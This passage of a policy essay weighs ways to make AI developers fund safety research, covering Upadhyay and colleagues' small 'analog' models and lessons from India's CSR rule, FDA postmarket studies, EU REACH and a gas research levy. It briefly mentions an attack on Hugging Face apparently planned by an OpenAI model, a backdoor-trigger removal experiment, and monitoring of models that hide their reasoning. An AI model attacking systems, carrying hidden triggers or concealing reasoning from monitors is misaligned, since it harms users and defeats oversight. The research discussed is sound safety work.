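Developers could instead give outsiders computing power, credits to use their models, or supervised access to the models' inner workings. For example, $50 million of credits could pay for the computing in 125 investigations like METR's into the Hugging Face attack. But a developer could value the credits at list price even though they cost much less to provide, or offer them when its chips would otherwise be idle. A quota in chip-hours, with a guaranteed share at busy times, would be harder to game.

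As with evaluators, an independent body should decide who gets access, and secure enclaves could help protect the weights.

### Small copies for everyone

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a much cheaper form of access. Any company that released a frontier model would also have to release an "analog", a small model of similar design that the company had trained on the same data and then trained further to imitate the large one. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 per cent as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as the large model. Anyone could download it to look for flaws or try out safeguards, and the developer could then apply the findings to the large model.

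The company would publish the analog's weights, a general description of the data, and the training scripts or equivalent documentation one to three months after the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest making the scheme voluntary for the first year and compulsory after that. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, about 0.1 per cent of the cost of training a frontier model. Most of that would be spent on training. Even if staff costs doubled the total, it would be a tiny fraction of the $50 million levy.

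The proposal depends on whether lessons from small models apply to large ones. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers gave a model with 0.5 billion parameters a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, then found an adjustment to its inner workings that almost eliminated the behaviour. They adapted the adjustment to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the trigger's success rate from about 100 per cent to under 5 per cent. Other researchers transferred adjustments from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

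These results are encouraging, but the larger models had at most eight times as many parameters as the smaller ones. Under the proposal, the frontier model would have 20 to 200 times as many as its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in very large models. A small analog probably couldn't plan an attack like the one on Hugging Face, so researchers couldn't use it to learn why the larger model did.

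It is also uncertain how much an analog would add, because researchers can already download many small models. The paper counts more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used versions of Meta's open Llama models. An analog would give researchers a model closely related to a particular commercial one, with the same data and perhaps some of the same faults. That would help most with problems that come from the data, and less with problems that depend on a model being highly capable.

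Upadhyay and colleagues expect analogs to speed up AI progress in general and consider that a benefit. People who want a quota so that safety research can catch up may disagree. Companies may also worry that the training scripts would reveal their methods. The size range hides how large the main model is, and Upadhyay and colleagues would let companies keep sensitive methods and detailed data private. But the more a company leaves out, the harder it is to confirm that the analog resembles the main model. An outside auditor could compare the two in private.

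A company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the proposal requires a security check before release, and a regulator could restrict a risky analog to approved researchers. The duty would apply only to released models. OpenAI had not released the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so researchers would have had no analog of it to study. Legislators could close this gap by requiring companies to provide an analog, at least to approved researchers, within a few months of first using a model internally.

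## What happened when other industries had to fund or carry out research?

The closest evidence on how a quota or levy for AI safety research would work comes from other industries. India required large companies to spend a percentage of their profits on social causes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) orders drug companies to run specific studies, while the European Union makes chemical companies supply a standard set of safety data. American gas pipeline companies collected a levy that a separate institute spent on research.

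### India's 2 per cent rule

India's rule is the best available test of requiring companies to spend a fixed percentage of profit. Dharmapala and Khanna studied it using company accounts and share prices in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (2016). The rule took effect in the financial year that ended in March 2015. It covered companies with net profit above 50 million rupees (about $770,000), or with sales or net worth above higher thresholds. Each had to spend at least 2 per cent of its three-year average profit on causes such as education, health or the environment, or explain why it hadn't. Spending in the normal course of business didn't count.

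A committee of the company's own directors decided what to fund. The rule was expected to cover more than 3,000 companies and about $2 billion in spending, according to the paper *Beyond disclosure*. The rule did not require anyone outside the company to judge whether the money achieved anything.

Most companies had never had to disclose this kind of spending, so it is hard to compare their behaviour before and after the rule. The 100 largest listed companies were an exception, and Dharmapala and Khanna found complete figures for 55 of them.

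| | 45 companies that spent less than 2 per cent in 2014 | 10 companies that spent 2 per cent or more in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of profit, 2014 | 0.8 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
| Average share of profit, 2015 | 1.5 per cent | 2.2 per cent |
| Total spending, 2014 | 14.1 billion rupees | 16.4 billion rupees |
| Total spending, 2015 | 22.6 billion rupees | 13 billion rupees |

Companies below the threshold spent more, while those above it spent less. Total spending rose by about 16 per cent, but cuts by the ten leading companies offset 40 per cent of the increase from the others.

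Companies with unusually high or low spending in one year often move back towards the average in the next, with or without a new law. Dharmapala and Khanna checked whether this explained the changes in spending. The typical company spent about 1 per cent, so if this were the whole explanation, companies that had spent between 1 and 2 per cent should have cut back. Those companies spent more instead, and in 2015 a large cluster of companies appeared at almost exactly 2 per cent. The sample is small and has no comparison group, since the rule covered every company in it, but the cluster is hard to explain without the rule.

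Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that generous companies cut back because it had become more expensive to stand out. Spending 4 per cent had set a company apart when others spent nothing. Once everyone spent 2 per cent, it might have needed to spend 8 per cent to stand out as much, and some companies may have decided that this wasn't worth the cost. The figure in the law may also have come to look like the normal amount. Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022) quotes an Indian executive who said that giving used to build the company's reputation but "now it's just about legal compliance".

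That brief summarizes a second study, *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023). The study also found that companies that had voluntarily spent heavily cut that spending, by 33 per cent according to the brief, and spent more on advertising.

The Columbia brief reports that total spending fell, but Dharmapala and Khanna found an increase, both among the 55 large companies and in a sample of nearly 4,000, where the rule raised the share of covered companies that spent anything by about 33 percentage points. They had to count missing figures as zero in the larger sample, so some of that increase may be better reporting. The rule's overall effect on spending is therefore uncertain, but both studies found that some companies treated the minimum as a maximum.

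Many companies didn't reach the minimum either. Of 53 large companies with usable data, about a third spent 2 per cent or more in the first year. Nearly all the rest gave an explanation, often a weak one, such as the difficulty of finding good causes in time. A company that neither spent the minimum nor explained why originally faced a fine of 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 for each day after. With 50 million rupees in profit, it would owe 1 million in social spending, but a full year's fine would be only 374,000. Its officers could also be fined.

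#### What the same behaviour would do to an AI quota

In the earlier example of five AI developers, a quota of 5 per cent of staff, or 100 people at each company, added a total of 160 people to safety research at the three companies below the quota. That assumed the two leaders, which already had 160 and 200 people on safety research, wouldn't cut back.

The ten leading Indian companies cut about 70 per cent of their spending above the line. If the two leading developers did the same, they would move about 114 people off safety research, and the quota would add only 46 people overall. The Indian companies below the line closed about 58 per cent of their gap. If the three lagging developers also closed only 58 per cent of theirs, they would add 93 people and the total would fall by 21.

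India's rule let companies explain why they hadn't spent the money instead of spending it, so a stricter law should get more from the companies that spend the least. It wouldn't stop those that spend the most from cutting back. Legislators could forbid a company to spend far less than its own recent average, but companies would then have a reason not to raise their spending in a good year.

### Studies that the FDA orders after approving a drug

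The FDA orders a company to do a particular study rather than spend a set percentage on research. The study might investigate a possible side effect, test the drug in children, or confirm that a drug approved on early evidence works. The company carries out the study on an agreed timetable and reports its progress every year. The FDA then reviews the final report and decides whether the company has met the requirement.

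Because the FDA specifies the question a study must answer, a company can't comply by relabelling work it was already doing. Companies might have run some of these studies anyway, and the FDA's figures don't show how many. But a study of a drug's possible harms could reduce the drug's sales, so it seems likely that many of the studies wouldn't have been run without the requirement.

The main problem has been delay. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* counts 1,636 required studies that were open at the end of September 2024, of which 70 per cent were on schedule. But that figure includes 616 studies that weren't due to start yet. Of the other 1,020, 489 (48 per cent) were late or had ended early.

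Drug companies also agree to some studies that the FDA doesn't require. The table shows the status, as of September 2024, of both kinds of study from the 2018 financial year.

| Status | Required studies (316) | Studies that companies agreed to (100) |
|---|---|---|
| FDA accepted the completed study | 35 per cent | 69 per cent |
| FDA released the company from the study | 20 per cent | 13 per cent |
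| Company had sent its final report | 6 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Under way and on schedule | 10 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Not yet due to start | 4 per cent | None |
| Late | 24 per cent | 10 per cent |

The voluntary promises have the better record, but the two groups contain different kinds of study, so this doesn't mean that compulsion slows research down. More than half of the required studies that were off schedule were trials in children, which can be hard to recruit for. The FDA also usually measures delay against the original timetable, even when it has accepted that a company needs more time. Still, these figures show that a legal duty doesn't guarantee that research will be done on time.

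Researchers and the FDA have argued about how to measure companies' progress on these studies. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, a group of researchers found that companies had completed 54 per cent of studies dating from 2009 and 2010 after five to six years, and had not started 20 per cent. FDA officials replied that 88 per cent of required studies were on schedule in 2015, and that the researchers had mixed required studies with voluntary ones and ignored justified delays. Both sets of figures could be right, since a study can be on schedule for years without producing a result. An AI regulator should therefore publish how many projects companies have finished, as well as how many are on time.

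The agency's older cases show how long the work can take. When Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in September 2007, the agency's drug centre had 1,553 outstanding studies, some required and some voluntary, according to *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. By the end of 2024, companies had completed 1,119 and the FDA had released them from 406, leaving 28 open after 17 years. The FDA releases a company when a study is no longer feasible or useful, or when the company has withdrawn the drug, so more than a quarter of the closed cases never met the original requirement.

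A drug company that misses a deadline for a required safety study breaks the law unless it can show "good cause". *FDA's Unimproved Enforcement of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, a critical journal article, points out that the law leaves the FDA to decide what that means. The FDA could fine the company or stop it from selling the drug across state lines, but a sales ban would hurt patients who need the drug, which may make the threat less believable. Companies don't always meet even the simplest duty, which is to report their progress. Of the 750 progress reports due in the 2024 financial year, 13 per cent had not arrived by the end of that year.

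Some evidence suggests that the required studies are useful. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues) compared drugs from before and after the 2007 law. According to the medical journal AJMC's report on the paper, the first safety action took about a third as long to come when the FDA had used the law to require a study at approval. The studies may have revealed problems sooner. But the FDA probably orders more studies of drugs that already worry it, and would likely act sooner on them anyway.

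### Safety files with the safety data missing

The EU's REACH regulation takes a third approach by requiring companies that make or import a chemical in large enough amounts to register it and supply data on its hazards. Companies that sell the same chemical normally register it together. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) then checks some of the registrations.

Many files have failed ECHA's checks. The agency asked for more information after 168 of 183 checks in 2016, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017), and after 151 of 222 (68 per cent) in 2017, according to the Food Packaging Forum, which follows research on chemicals in packaging. The gaps mostly concerned serious harms, such as damage to genes, fertility or unborn children.

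ECHA picks many of the files it checks because it suspects that something is missing or that the chemical is dangerous, so these rates overstate the problem across all files. But non-compliance was evidently common outside those files too. The Food Packaging Forum reports that two German government bodies looked at chemicals produced in high volumes and found that only 31 per cent had compliant registrations.

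Most companies supplied the missing information after ECHA asked for it. This is the clearest evidence of additional work in any of the four cases, because the companies had filed without the data and provided it only after ECHA checked. ECHA works with EU member states to enforce the rules against companies that still don't comply.

But the agency can't check every file. Between 2009 and 2025 it reviewed 16,100 files, 23.5 per cent of those submitted, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*. So a company that left out an expensive test had a fair chance of selling its chemical for years before anyone noticed.

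ChemLinked reports that in 2025 ECHA also looked at 13 files from companies that had left a joint registration to file alone, and almost all the files failed. The sample is small, and ECHA was looking for gaps. But companies that share the cost of a test would plausibly leave out fewer tests than companies that pay for each one alone.

### The gas levy that pipelines could escape

The Gas Research Institute (GRI) was the closest thing to the research levy described earlier. The gas industry set it up in 1976, during gas shortages, after the federal energy regulator encouraged companies to pool their research. GRI had no laboratories of its own; it planned a research programme and paid universities, laboratories and others to carry it out.

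From 1978 to 1992, GRI's member pipelines added the same small charge to every unit of gas they carried. In the early 1990s, the charge was 1.51 cents per thousand cubic feet and supported a budget of $200 million a year, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Washington Funding for Gas Research*. Before adjusting for inflation, that is close to the $250 million that five AI developers would pay in the earlier example, so an intermediary can run a fund of this size by commissioning research from others.

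#### How GRI chose its projects

GRI proposed a programme each year, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had to approve it before pipelines could charge customers for it. An advisory council represented scientists, engineers, economists, consumers and environmental groups. FERC's staff reviewed the programme, so GRI could not fund whatever its member companies wanted.

In 1989 a federal appeals court also ordered FERC to consider whether research on gas appliances and other equipment had a reasonable chance of helping the customers who paid for it, within a reasonable time. FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997) accepts that customers must get real benefits in return.

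FERC thought that companies would never voluntarily pay for enough of this research, since the benefits were spread across the whole industry and its customers. William Hogan, a professor on GRI's board, told the regulator that each company could refuse to pay and still benefit, so nobody would pay.

But part of the programme helped particular groups, such as makers of gas-powered vehicles, who had more reason to pay for it themselves. In 1997 GRI put its research of general benefit at about $90 million and the rest at $45 million to $70 million. On those figures, 33 to 44 per cent of the programme was research that its direct beneficiaries might have funded voluntarily.

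FERC was confident that the research had lowered bills and saved energy. The American Gas Association gave new technology much of the credit for gas heating's 67 per cent share of new homes. Neither was neutral, because FERC had approved the programme and the association's members sold gas.

#### Why the surcharge ended

Competition undermined the levy from the late 1980s. Suppose a pipeline charges 50 cents to carry a unit of gas, plus 1.51 cents for research, and a rival offers the customer 50 cents with no research charge. The pipeline has to cut its total price to 50 cents to keep the customer, but it still owes GRI the research charge, so its shareholders pay it.

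Two pipeline companies, ANR and United, left GRI for this reason, and GRI feared that others would follow. In 1993 FERC approved a settlement that let pipelines drop the research charge when they offered a discount, and pass on to GRI only what they collected. That kept members from leaving but made GRI's income smaller and less certain.

In 1997 FERC proposed a charge on all gas that interstate pipelines carried, whether or not the pipeline was a GRI member. No pipeline could have discounted or avoided it. This would have dealt with the competitive problem for research of general benefit, but opposition forced a compromise, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998). The parties agreed instead to phase out the surcharge over seven years, by 31 December 2004.

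That year GRI's successor, the Gas Technology Institute, asked to bring it back at $48 million a year. Lorenzetti (2004) reports in *GTI debates* that the gas association and the US Department of Transportation supported the request, while gas producers and industrial customers opposed it. The institute argued that it was a separate organization and had never signed the 1998 agreement. But it shared a president with GRI, and GRI's website sent visitors to the institute's. FERC rejected the request in its *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004), because the institute had taken GRI's money and was therefore bound by GRI's promise.

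### Which lessons carry over to AI?

The Indian experience probably applies to AI because safety work also affects a developer's reputation. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on recruits noticing which companies do more than their rivals. A quota could weaken that incentive if every company could advertise that it met the legal standard. Publishing each company's exact share might help, but India also made companies disclose their spending, and the leaders cut back anyway. The size of the effect could be quite different in AI because, with only about five large developers, the result would depend on what one or two managers decided, which can't be predicted from the average behaviour of Indian companies.

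The FDA's way of choosing research questions would suit AI better than its timetable would. An AI regulator could order a developer to find out, for example, whether its monitoring still works when a model hides its reasoning. It would be harder to pass off product work as an answer to that question than to count it towards a general research quota. However, six years after the FDA ordered its 2018 studies, it had accepted just over a third of them as complete. An approved drug stays the same while researchers study it, but METR warned in its pilot report that its conclusions about AI agents could be out of date within months. An AI regulator would need to set deadlines in months and choose questions that apply to the next model as well as the present one.

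An AI law would also have to release developers from studies that no longer mattered, probably more often than the FDA does. The FDA sometimes issues a revised requirement when it closes an old one, as it did 19 times in the 2024 financial year. An AI law could make such replacements routine, so that a developer couldn't avoid the work by waiting until the question was obsolete.

The European problem is much easier to solve when there are few companies. ECHA had tens of thousands of files to check. If five AI developers each ran 25 safety projects, as in the earlier example, a certifier would have only 125 to follow and could examine every one each year. A company should therefore not be allowed to count a project that nobody has examined.

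But judging the projects would be harder. A chemical company has to supply particular kinds of data, so an official can see when a test for harm to unborn children is missing. Researchers don't agree on a similar list of tests for AI, and a certifier could confirm that a team had worked hard on a question without knowing whether its method was any good. The failure rate under REACH was high even though the tests were fairly settled. For AI, the certifier would need working researchers to review the results, and some of them would disagree.

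GRI's experience suggests that a levy has to cover every competitor. Even a charge on all AI sales in the United States would miss models that people download for free and run themselves. A small charge might not drive many customers to those models, but the gas surcharge was also small and still caused trouble once customers could bargain over price. If developers were charged a share of their revenue, they would at least owe less when they gave discounts, whereas GRI's early members owed a fixed amount whatever they collected.

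The small number of developers makes a levy more fragile in another way. If five companies paid equally and one found a way to avoid paying, the fund would lose a fifth of its income at once. Congress could protect research that takes several years by letting the fund build up a reserve.

Legislators should also avoid copying the test the court applied to GRI, which asked whether gas customers would benefit from the research they paid for. That was a reasonable test for gas research, but AI safety research is mainly meant to protect the public. A fund that had to show benefits to paying customers would tend to favour making products more reliable over preventing catastrophes. A statute could prevent this by naming the public as the intended beneficiary.

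None of the four cases can settle whether compulsory research would make AI safer. The Indian studies measured spending, the FDA and ECHA mostly counted studies and files, and the claims about GRI's benefits came largely from its supporters. If legislators adopt a quota or a levy for AI, they should pay for an independent review from the start and collect figures on each company's safety research before the law takes effect. India didn't collect such early figures for most companies, which is one reason researchers still disagree about whether its rule increased total spending.
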